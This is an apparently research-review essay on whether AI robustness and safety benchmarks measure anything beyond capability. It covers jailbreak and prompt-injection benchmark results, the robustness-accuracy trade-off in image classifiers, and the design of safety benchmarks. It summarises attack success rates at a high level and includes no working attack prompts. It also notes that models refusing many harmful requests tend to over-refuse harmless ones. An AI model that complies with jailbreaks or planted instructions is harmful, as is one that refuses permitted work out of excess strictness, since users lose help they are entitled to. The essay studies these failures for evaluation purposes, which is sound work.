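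Results on the older kind of adversarial test support this view. ANLI and ImageNet-A consist of inputs that earlier models got wrong. Ren and colleagues think these tests may once have measured something distinct, but by 2024 they measured little besides ability. In AdvGLUE, altering the questions scarcely changed the correlation between performance and ability, which was 61.7% for the original questions and 65.5% for the altered ones.

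A model fails a jailbreak test by competently doing what the attacker wants, which greater ability makes easier, whereas it fails on ANLI by getting something wrong. The pattern is clearest in base models, whose scores on the three jailbreak tests had correlations with ability between −61.5% and −79.2%. On the same harmful requests with no attack attached, the correlation was already −65.5% for base models, against −18.2% for chat models. A weak base model that replies with nonsense passes such a test, so part of the negative correlation probably reflects competence at harmful tasks rather than any special weakness to attack.

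Ren and colleagues conclude that, because computation keeps getting cheaper and models keep growing, safety researchers should leave alone the problems that growth will solve and work on those that will remain. If developers widely adopted a training technique that made resistance to attack rise with scale, that problem would move into the first group and researchers could turn to something else.

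### What the correlations leave open

A low correlation between a benchmark's scores and models' ability does not show that the benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues point out. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would have a correlation near zero. A high correlation shows that scores tend to rise with ability, but not that they rise far enough. It is based on how models rank rather than how well they score, so it could be high even if every model failed most of the test, as long as the more capable ones failed slightly less.

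The −41.8% for gradient attacks on images comes from 63 adversarially trained models, most of them versions of four related network designs that differ mainly in the strength of the attack used in training. It therefore reflects the effect of attack strength, which may itself reduce accuracy, more than what happens as ordinary classifiers improve. The 97.9% for ImageNet-A comes from a different panel of ordinary classifiers, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Nearly all ordinary classifiers would probably score close to zero under a gradient attack, leaving little difference to rank them by.

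The language panels are small. With 26 independent models, a correlation of −28% would have a 95% interval of roughly −60% to +12%, and one of 20% would have an interval of roughly −20% to +55%. The models were not independent, since eight of the 26 chat models belong to the Qwen-1.5 family. The three jailbreak tests are not separate pieces of evidence either. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reanalyses the same data and finds that they clearly correlate with one another, while most of the other tests with a low capabilities correlation do not. The results make a strong positive link between ability and resistance to jailbreaks unlikely, but they are weak evidence that resistance falls as chat models improve. They do not rule out a moderate positive link between ability and calibration.

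The calibration figure also depends on the questions used. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the correlation for RMS calibration error was 47.9%, above the threshold Ren and colleagues set for a low correlation. It fell to −7.0% after they tuned how concentrated each model's probabilities were. They did not test robustness to corruptions such as fog and blur, though other researchers have found that accuracy under many natural shifts in the data rises closely with ordinary accuracy.

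### Models of 2025 and 2026

All the language models in those panels had open weights and date from 2024 or earlier. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the comparison on newer models. It measured ability as the average of rescaled scores on MMLU and GPQA, a graduate-level science exam. Among 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, ability had a correlation of only +8% with safety under three published jailbreak templates. With 41 models the correlation was +34%, with an interval from +3% to +60%. Both correlations are positive, unlike the one from 2024, and the larger panel slightly supports the view, although chance could explain the difference between the two panels. Ability correlated more strongly, at +60%, with success on ordinary retail customer-service tasks.

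Models of similar ability differed in safety depending on who made them. Among the seven organisations with at least three models in the comparison, Wang and colleagues found that the developer accounted for about 57% of the variation in jailbreak ranks after adjusting for ability. This fits the view that resistance to jailbreaks comes mainly from developers' efforts to prevent them, but it doesn't prove it, because the two exams used to measure ability may miss some kind of ability that matters here.

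The same work shows that small panels of models can mislead. Two of the safety scores had a correlation of −64% across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +2% across 18. Some of the other recent evidence also comes from small panels. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) finds a correlation of −12% across ten models between a model's size and the success of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, which is indistinguishable from zero. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares three Anthropic models. It finds that 8.19% of attacks succeeded against the newest, Fable 5.1, compared with 2.72% against its predecessor, Fable 5, and 5.76% against Opus 4.8. This shows that a newer model need not be more robust, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

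Other measures of ability give similar results. *PropensityBench* (2025) finds a positive correlation of only about 10% between how well models avoid unsafe behaviour and their standing on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between anonymous answers. Ren and colleagues had treated the same leaderboard as a test of alignment and found that it mostly tracked ability. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that, in a public contest to break agents, more capable models were somewhat less vulnerable overall, but that this pattern largely disappeared on closer examination of individual models.

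In the broadest recent study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Their findings held for models released before and after October 2024. Like Ren and colleagues, they found that some safety benchmarks, including several on ethics and bias, mainly track ability. Refusal tests showed a different pattern. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a good refusal score may partly measure strictness. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) likewise found that strictness of refusal was one of three factors behind most of the differences between 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, along with truthfulness and harm that depends on context.

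Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks tended to rank models alike if both used a language model to grade free-form answers. This predicted agreement better than whether the benchmarks were presented as measuring the same thing. In Ren and colleagues' language results, the adversarial tests that track ability have fixed right answers, whereas the jailbreak tests are scored on free-form replies, so some of the 2024 split between them may come from the format. Format cannot explain the split among the image tests, which all count correct labels, but the panels differ there.

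None of these newer studies repeats the comparison between ability and RMS calibration error. The closest evidence favours the view. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration and robustness to accidental faults generally improved with model size in agents released up to mid-2026.

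## The view that robustness costs accuracy

Other researchers think that improving a model's accuracy can make it less resistant to attack, and vice versa. If they are right, developers who train and select models for accuracy alone would tend to end up with the ones that are easiest to attack, which would make accuracy a misleading measure of safety as well as an incomplete one.

The dispute is mainly about adversarial robustness. Robustness to corruptions seems to conflict less with accuracy. When Siedel and colleagues trained classifiers on images with a little random noise, accuracy on clean images rose slightly.

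### A task in which the two must conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that robustness and accuracy conflict in a simple invented task. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, and d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

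With d = 1,000, η = 0.1 and p = 0.95, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 54% of the time. But the average of all 1,000 weak features has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 1/√1,000, or about 0.032. Its mean is more than three standard deviations from zero, on the same side as the label, so a classifier that uses the sign of the average is right about 99.9% of the time.

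An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.2, can subtract 0.2y from each weak feature. This moves the mean of their average from 0.1y to −0.1y, and the averaging classifier's accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The same attacker can shrink the strong feature only from 1 to 0.8, which doesn't change its sign, so the classifier that relies on it still scores 95%.

No cleverer classifier can have the best of both. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

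robust accuracy ≤ δp / (1 − p)

against any attacker with a budget of 2η or more. With p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ. A classifier with 96% accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% accuracy at most 19%.

The proof rests on the fact that the attack gives the weak features exactly the distribution they have under the other label. An attacked input whose strong feature is right therefore looks just like an ordinary input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier has to treat the two alike, so whenever it gets the attacked input right, it gets the ordinary one wrong. Write a for its error rate on ordinary inputs whose strong feature is right, and b for its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong. Then

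ordinary error = pa + (1 − p)b

accuracy under this attack = (1 − p)a + pb

Since p is at least one half, accuracy under attack cannot exceed p/(1 − p) times the ordinary error. In this task, a classifier can therefore succeed against the attacker only by making mistakes on ordinary inputs.

More data would not help, because the theorem applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution. Tsipras and colleagues also show that if η is slightly larger (at least 4/√d, or 0.126 here), ordinary training gives a standard linear classifier more than 99% accuracy without an attack and less than 1% under attack. Adversarial training produces a classifier that ignores the weak features and has accuracy p in both cases.

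They found a similar pattern in real photographs. An ordinary network correctly classified 92.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images. The table shows the results of training the same kind of network against attackers with increasingly large budgets, then attacking it with the budget used in training.

| Budget (out of 255) | Accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy of the ordinary network |
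|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% |

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise accuracy when training images were scarce, especially on handwritten digits. As they added images, the gain shrank and eventually became a loss.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found a related pattern in classifiers given only ordinary training. Among 18 ImageNet classifiers, the more accurate ones could be fooled by smaller changes to an image. On the paper's fitted curve, the change an attacker needs shrinks by about two thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. This may be because a classifier has to be sensitive to small details to tell dog breeds apart, and an attacker can use that sensitivity.

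### Choosing a point between the two

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors that a classifier makes under attack into two parts:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. The sum allows a classifier to lower both parts together, but Zhang and colleagues give an example in which it can't. The inputs are points on a line, which is divided into strips of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no ordinary error, but every point is within ε of a strip with the other label, so the classifier's robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives every point the same label has an ordinary error of 50%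 and a robust error of 50%.

The example is a little unfair to the perfect classifier. When an attacker moves a point into the next strip, the point's correct label changes. The classifier gives the new correct label, but the definition of robust error counts it as a mistake.

Their training method, TRADES, makes the balance adjustable. It minimises the average of

loss( f(x), y ) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss( f(x + δ), f(x) )

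The left-hand term penalises wrong answers on clean inputs. The right-hand term penalises the classifier if its output changes when an attacker alters the input, whether or not the output was correct. A developer who cares more about resisting attacks chooses a larger β.

On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0% and raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7%. Raising β to 5 lowered accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6 points. On handwritten digits, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered accuracy by a quarter of a point and raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points. The accuracy lost for each point of robust accuracy gained evidently depends on the task, and it grows as robustness increases.

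### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

The weak features of Tsipras and colleagues are invented, and real photographs might contain nothing like them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for them. They count as a feature any number that one can compute from an image, such as how furry the object looks. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature g (scaled to average zero) is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

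E[ y · g(x) ] > 0

It is robust if it still tends to agree after an attacker has done the worst:

E[ min over allowed δ of y · g(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails the robustness condition helps on ordinary images, but an attacker can turn it against the classifier.

To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, picked another class at random, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and gave it the new label. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs labelled as ships, for example. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained normally.

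They also ran a harsher version in which the new label depended on the old one. For instance, every dog was labeled a cat. A network that relied on what people can see in these images would get the real test wrong. The network still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned from patterns that people don't see and that also occur in ordinary photographs. The result would also explain why an attack designed for one network often fools another, since both may have learned the same patterns.

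A classifier that gives up useful information should usually lose some accuracy, but the loss may be small if robust features carry the same information. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe a task with fragile features in which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. On that task, ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, and only adversarial training finds the one that is both accurate and robust.

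*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile features are. If they were as good as ordinary ones, a network should learn good general representations from them alone. According to the summary in *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), the fragile features work when the network learns from labels but do poorly when it learns without labels or must transfer what it learned to another task. So giving them up might hurt performance less in a general-purpose model than in a classifier built for one benchmark.

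### The reply that real classes are far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the invented tasks are misleading because their classes overlap. In four image collections, they measured the distance from each image to the nearest one with a different label, defined as the largest difference in any single colour value. The closest such pair in CIFAR-10 is 54 apart on a scale of 0 to 255. An attacker is usually allowed to change each value by up to 8, so the two images would still be at least 38 apart even if both were changed. Apart from a few duplicates and very noisy images, the smallest distance in each collection was at least three times the attacker's usual limit.

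If classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust by assigning each input to the class with the closest member. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, it is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other class, so its label stays correct. For CIFAR-10, r would be 27, more than three times the usual limit on an attacker's changes.

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't contradict this. In their example, the strong feature sometimes indicates the wrong label and the other features are normally distributed, with no limit on their values, so inputs with different labels can be arbitrarily close together. The same is true in the TRADES example, because the strips touch.

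However, the classifier in the proof needs access to every possible image of each class, including those nobody has photographed. A real classifier has only its training set, and labelling photographs by the nearest training image in raw pixels works badly even without an attack. The proof shows that a good classifier exists but doesn't show how to find it. Yang and colleagues also measured only the images in the collections, so they can't rule out rare pairs that are much closer together. They warn that curated benchmarks may give a false sense of security, since real tasks are messier and attackers needn't limit themselves to small changes.

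Their training results are stronger evidence for their view, I think, than the distances.

An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of its training images, and about 93% of them under attack. On test images, these figures fell to 83.5% and 43.5%. The network was therefore both accurate and robust on its training images, but neither property fully generalized to new ones.

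Yang and colleagues then added dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training to keep it from fitting the training data too closely. In a TRADES network that reads house numbers, dropout raised accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. If the two were strictly at odds, a generic improvement in training should not have raised both. With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, however, dropout raised accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points.

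### The size of the gap

Papers on adversarial training usually report a robust model's accuracy without giving an ordinary model's accuracy for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) supplies this comparison for 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The middle columns of the table compare the ten most robust models on each test with the median ordinary model trained without extra data. The last column covers every robust model for which Bunzel could find the accuracy of exactly the same network design after ordinary training.

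| Test | Mean accuracy, ten most robust | Median ordinary model | Gap in points | Mean gap to the same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value changed by up to 8/255 | 93.65% | 98.70% | 5.05 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, limit on the total change | 93.80% | 98.70% | 4.90 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, each value changed by up to 8/255 | 74.87% | 90.00% | 15.13 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, each value changed by up to 4/255 | 77.94% | 82.50% | 4.56 | 8.52 |

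Robust models lose about three times as much accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of small photographs, as on CIFAR-10, which has ten. One robust ImageNet model was 0.39 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, possibly because Bunzel took the figures for ordinary models from an older training recipe. The newest robust model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the table may overstate how much accuracy the best current methods lose.

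A five-point loss in clean accuracy can be enough to deter developers. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.3%. Compared with an ordinary model that got 98.7% of clean images right and none of the attacked ones, it would give more right answers overall only if attackers supplied more than about 6% of the inputs. For CIFAR-100, the threshold is about 25%. Few systems face attacks that often, so a developer who went by average accuracy would nearly always pick the ordinary model, even if the rare attacks did most of the harm.

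### Attempts to close it

One way to reduce the loss of accuracy is to use more data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses an ordinary model to label extra images, then trains the robust model on those as well. Another way is to combine two models. MixedNUTS mixes the outputs of a robust classifier and an ordinary one. It has the smallest gap to the best ordinary model, 4.27 points, in Bunzel's comparison on the CIFAR-10 test that lets an attacker change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

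Recent work has moved to vision-language models, which connect images with text. CLIP, a widely used one, classifies a photograph by finding the description that fits it best. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined adversarially trained versions of CLIP and found that most of the robustness came from the first few layers, while changes to the deeper layers mostly reduced accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image.

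They therefore left all of CLIP's weights unchanged and made two additions near the input. A filter blurs out the finest detail, where small attacks have much of their effect. Then a fixed pattern, fitted on 2,000 attacked images, replaces most of the output of the first attention block, where the network first combines information from across the image. The table gives averages over 16 data sets, with an attack budget of 4 out of 255. FARE, an earlier method, retrains the image network on 1.28 million images.

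| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy under a standard attack (PGD) | Accuracy under a newer attack (APGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 69.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CLIP with FARE | 56.2% | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| CLIP with the two additions | 67.0% | 53.5% | 57.2% |

The loss in accuracy falls from 13.6 points to 2.8. Nie and colleagues also report better robustness than FARE under the APGD attack, but the two models are equally robust under PGD. APGD is meant to be the stronger attack, yet PGD did more damage to their model, which suggests that APGD was not finding the most damaging changes. An attack designed to target the filter and the fixed pattern might do even more damage.

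The loss of accuracy also varies by dataset. Accuracy fell by less than a point on Caltech-256, a collection of images of everyday objects, but by about nine points on photographs of food and on satellite images. Texture probably matters more for the latter two, and blurring removes some of it. This is consistent with fine detail being both useful and easy to attack.

### Whether the conflict is inherent

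For some data, no training method can remove the conflict between robustness and accuracy. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves this for a wider family of tasks than the original example. The model sees labelled examples, then labels a new input that an attacker may have altered. In the simplest case, the features are independent, and feature i has mean μᵢ times the label and variance λᵢ. The most accurate classifier weights feature i by μᵢ/λᵢ, and the most robust one weights it by μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), where τ grows with how much the attacker can change the input.

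Suppose a classifier uses two features, the first with mean 1 and variance 1, and the second with mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. The most accurate classifier gives the second feature 20 times the weight of the first and is right 98.7% of the time. An attacker who can move the input by a distance of about 0.25 reduces its accuracy to 49%. The most robust classifier for that budget (τ = 0.2) weights the features almost equally, and is right 89% of the time on ordinary inputs and 80% under attack. These figures would be the same with unlimited data.

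If the two variances were equal, both formulas would give the same classifier up to scale, and the conflict would disappear even though the classes still overlapped. For the conflict to arise, the data must also contain features that are reliable on ordinary inputs but small enough for an attacker to reverse.

For invisible changes to clear photographs, the conflict between robustness and accuracy seems to come more from present methods and data than from the task itself. The classes in the benchmarks are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust, and networks achieve both on their training images. Accuracy and robustness have also improved together. In 2019 the best-known TRADES model had 84.9% accuracy and 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The most robust model of 2024 in Bunzel's comparison improved these figures by about 9 and 19 points, against changes of practically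 the same size. It was a larger network, and how much size improves robustness is a separate question, but a fixed trade-off would not have allowed both figures to rise. Such changes also rarely fool people, which is another reason to doubt that the conflict is unavoidable, although Tsipras and colleagues note that models beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using fragile patterns that people ignore.

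Adversarial training still lowered ordinary accuracy in newer experiments. In Kumano's tests on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, ordinary accuracy fell by 3.4 points, which was no larger than the variation between runs.

The case against using accuracy as the only target does not depend on an inherent conflict between accuracy and robustness. In the task that Ilyas and colleagues describe, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training still produces a fragile one because the two classifiers are equally accurate and the training objective does not favour the robust one.

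## The view that the usual tests do not measure safety

Some researchers accept that safety needs more than accuracy but doubt that the standard tests measure what accuracy leaves out. If they are right, a developer who gives up five points of accuracy for a better robustness score may make the system little safer. Their concern differs from that of Ren and colleagues, who asked whether safety scores merely track ability, because a score that is unrelated to ability may still fail to track harm.

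### Attackers rarely need invisible changes

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues found that more than fifty papers on defences used the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly. They then looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, and found none.

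The real attackers they describe have more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but viewers will put up with cropping or a wide border. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement but can design the image from scratch. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition can show the camera anything.

Papers on defences often use the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could knock the sign over instead. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it works in any light and against every classifier. Signs also blow over in the wind, so car designers have to deal with missing signs anyway.

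Testers following the standard rules also ignore an attacker who submits unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. A defence that lowers accuracy on such inputs makes this attack easier. Based on the clean accuracies in Bunzel's comparison, the attacker would need about 16 tries against one of the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models and 77 against the median ordinary model.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, disagrees with this part of the argument. He thinks a model's security depends less on how many mistakes it makes than on whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them reliably and use them against other models. A gradient attack finds such mistakes in almost any undefended classifier. He would choose between accuracy and robustness by estimating how often attackers will be present.

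Gilmer and colleagues also tested a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to read handwritten digits and to resist attacks. Nobody had yet broken it under the standard rules. When Gilmer and colleagues changed the background by as much as they liked, leaving the digits themselves untouched and legible, the network's accuracy fell to zero. They also drew a line at a random angle across each digit, which required no knowledge of the network and typically took only six tries to cause a mistake. The network was never meant to withstand such changes, but someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter could easily make them.

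This criticism applies less to tests of jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which the attacker can usually write anything, as a real one can.

### The nearest mistake and the chance of a mistake

Researchers also use adversarial tests to judge how well a model will cope with accidents. One common score for a single prediction is the distance to the nearest input that would change it. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, argue that this distance is a poor guide, because noise does not search for the nearest mistake. They propose to measure the probability that the prediction stays the same:

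robustness of the prediction for x = 1 − P( f(x + noise) ≠ f(x) )

The noise follows a distribution that describes the errors likely for that particular input.

In a variant of one of their examples, suppose a classifier predicts clear weather only if two instrument readings are both above a limit. Each reading has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows three predictions of clear weather.

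| Prediction | Reading 1 above its limit by | Reading 2 above its limit by | Distance to the nearest change | Chance that noise changes the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 29% |
| B | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 16% |
| C | 0.9 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 18% |

A and B have the same distance, but noise is nearly twice as likely to change A, because an error in either reading can change it. C has the shortest distance but is still safer than A. If the first instrument were twice as precise, the chance for B would fall to about 2%, but its distance would stay the same.

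Scher and Trügler applied their measure to a neural network that uses ten weather variables to predict whether visibility at the airport in Graz, Austria, is below 10 kilometres. The weather data include ten alternative versions of each hour, which show how uncertain the values are. For many hours this uncertainty had almost no chance of changing the prediction, and a change was never more likely than not, which the distances alone could not have shown.

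The measure concerns stability, so a wrong prediction that stays wrong counts as robust. Using it also requires knowing what errors to expect. Scher and Trügler estimate the probability by drawing thousands of noisy copies of an input, and they think this works only when there are few input variables. Sampling is probably less of an obstacle than they suggest, because with 10,000 copies the standard error is at most half a percentage point, however many variables there are, although very rare failures need more copies. Describing the realistic errors in a photograph is much harder. *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions* (2022) applies the same definition to classifiers built from decision trees.

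Corruption tests such as ImageNet-C avoid the problem with distances because they count how often a model fails on randomly corrupted inputs. But they give fog and JPEG compression equal weight regardless of where the model will be used, and there is evidence that performance on artificial corruptions is a poor predictor of performance under natural shifts.

### Raising one score at a time

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University draws a broader conclusion from the results of Corso and colleagues, who evaluated more than 500 models that identify animal species, cancer in tissue or land use in satellite images. Corso and colleagues scored each model on accuracy, robustness to shifts, adversarial robustness, calibration and the ability to flag inputs unlike its training data. Almost every change to the training improved only one of these properties. For example,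 adding slightly edited copies of the training images affected robustness to shifts but brought no clear gain in calibration.

CSET argues that if an improvement in one metric does not carry over to the other four, it may not carry over to real-world performance either. The better score may not reflect a better grasp of the task, which would also help in situations that nobody tested.

Corso and colleagues attribute the pattern to underspecification. A modern network has so many adjustable parameters that very different settings can give the same test score. Developers who train or select for that score get one of these settings, and nothing in the process favours one that also works well in other conditions.

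The step from four measured properties to unmeasured ones is the weakest part of the argument. Performance in a new hospital depends on how the model handles that hospital's slides, and a test with slides from several new hospitals comes close to measuring that directly. Models that developers had first trained on large general collections of images were also an important exception to the pattern. They did better on all the reliability metrics, with slightly lower ordinary accuracy. The argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a gain that comes from tuning a model to one test, but it doesn't show that all gains are so narrow. CSET itself recommends choosing metrics for each use and warns standards bodies against a single test of reliability.

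### Counting failures without counting harm

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, most of which leave out how often a failure would occur in use and how bad it would be. Of these benchmarks, 79% rely solely or mainly on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled basis for the levels. The review also found that 81% test only for known risks with fixed triggers, and 68% use a single exchange with the model, although people often talk to chatbots at length. Yu and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by hand and regard the counts as approximate.

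They suggest a simple correction for how often people make each kind of request:

expected frequency of failure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, refused 97.8% of a benchmark's requests about self-harm and 95.1% of its hateful or toxic requests. In a collection of real conversations, about 5 requests in 10,000 concerned self-harm and 14 in 10,000 were hateful or toxic. If the model refused real requests as often as those in the benchmark, then in every million requests it would fail to refuse about 11 about self-harm and 69 that were hateful or toxic. Its failure rate on the benchmark is about twice as high for hateful or toxic requests as for self-harm, but in real use it would fail on them about six times as often. This calculation leaves out severity, and one failure on self-harm may well be worse than six on hateful or toxic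 requests.

Yu and colleagues include severity in their own trial benchmark, which covers teenagers in the United States who ask chatbots about mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate rests on rough assumptions about how often they use it. Whether such a measure is useful also depends on the decision it informs. This one may help a health agency decide which company to contact first, but the difference in popularity doesn't matter to a parent choosing between the two chatbots.

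### Three benchmarks and three rankings

A developer choosing a model for an agent may look at only one safety benchmark. Wang and colleagues tested whether the choice of benchmark matters by running three of them on the same 18 models from 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent measures whether an agent resists instructions planted in the data it reads. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes when a user requests it. The table shows the top model on each benchmark, with its rank among the 18 and its score, where 1 is the safest.

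| Model | R-Judge (balanced accuracy) | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1st (0.85) | 12th (0.76) | 8th (0.61) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 15th (0.59) | 1st (0.94) | 13th (0.42) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17th (0.52) | 17th (0.32) | 1st (0.89) |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a score on one of the three benchmarks can't substitute for a score on another, but not that any of the benchmarks is invalid. The three test different behaviour, so an agent that refuses a criminal's request may still obey a planted instruction. Llama-3.1-8B may also have ranked first partly because it attempted harmful tasks and failed, which AgentHarm counts as safe.

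They found a plainer fault in R-Judge's official score, called F1. It combines precision, the share of "unsafe" labels that are right, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" therefore has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results had lower F1 scores, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five distinguished safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsafe records and the share of safe records that a model labels correctly, gives the program 0.5, the same as guessing.

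### What defenders of the tests reply

Small changes to images became the standard test partly because testers can score them easily. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a tiny change, so testers know the right answer without asking anyone. A formula can define a small change, but no comparable formula defines a change that preserves what a picture shows. Goodfellow and his co-authors on *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* chose small changes as a toy problem and hoped that its solutions would carry over to harder ones.

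*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which Goodfellow also co-wrote, concedes that real attackers are rarely limited to small changes. But an attacker who may make large changes can also make small ones, so a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker. Resisting small changes does not guarantee that a model will resist such an attacker. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) likewise defend resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement for models in security-critical use in *Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* The ℓₚ in the title refers to the usual ways of measuring the size of a change.

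This reply works best when the attacker can submit a digital file. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign cannot set the value of each pixel in the car's camera, so they may not be able to cause a failure seen in the digital test. The reply is also a better argument for running the test than for training networks to pass it, because the digit-reading network passed the test on small changes but failed completely when only the background changed.

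A deliberate search can also find failures that random testing would miss. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* argues that if a determined attacker cannot make a system fail, accidents are unlikely to do so either. This argument is compatible with Scher and Trügler's objection, because a search can show that a failure exists and sampling can estimate how often it happens.

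Defenders can also compare a test with something outside it. Wang and colleagues found that AgentHarm scores correlated at +72% with safety on a separate jailbreak test, after adjusting for the models' general knowledge, though the interval was wide (+17% to +97%). Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so the result is evidence that AgentHarm measures willingness to comply, but neither test records harm to anyone. Corso and colleagues got closer to the conditions in which models are used by comparing artificial corruptions with real changes of hospital, place and time.

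### What would count as evidence about safety

A test of the model that reads road signs in a self-driving car, for example, would have to start from the harm, a crash. A misread sign matters only if the car does something dangerous as a result. Corso and colleagues note that safety is a property of the whole system in its setting, so testers need to know what the rest of the car does when the model is wrong.

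Tests for accidents should reflect the conditions the car will meet. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) weights evidence of robustness around an input by how often such inputs occur in use. Tests should also weight failures by severity. Attacks should not be weighted by past frequency, because attackers will repeat whatever works. Testers should instead allow the methods a real attacker could use, including putting tape or paint on the sign or a bag over it. Gilmer and colleagues suggest using some kinds of change only in the test, not in training, to find out whether a defence works against changes its designers did not prepare for.

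It must also be hard to get a good score with a useless strategy. A car that stopped at every sign would never miss a stop sign, so the test has to count needless stops too. Once the cars are on the road, their maker can check whether the test measures safety by seeing if versions with better scores have fewer crashes per kilometre under similar conditions.
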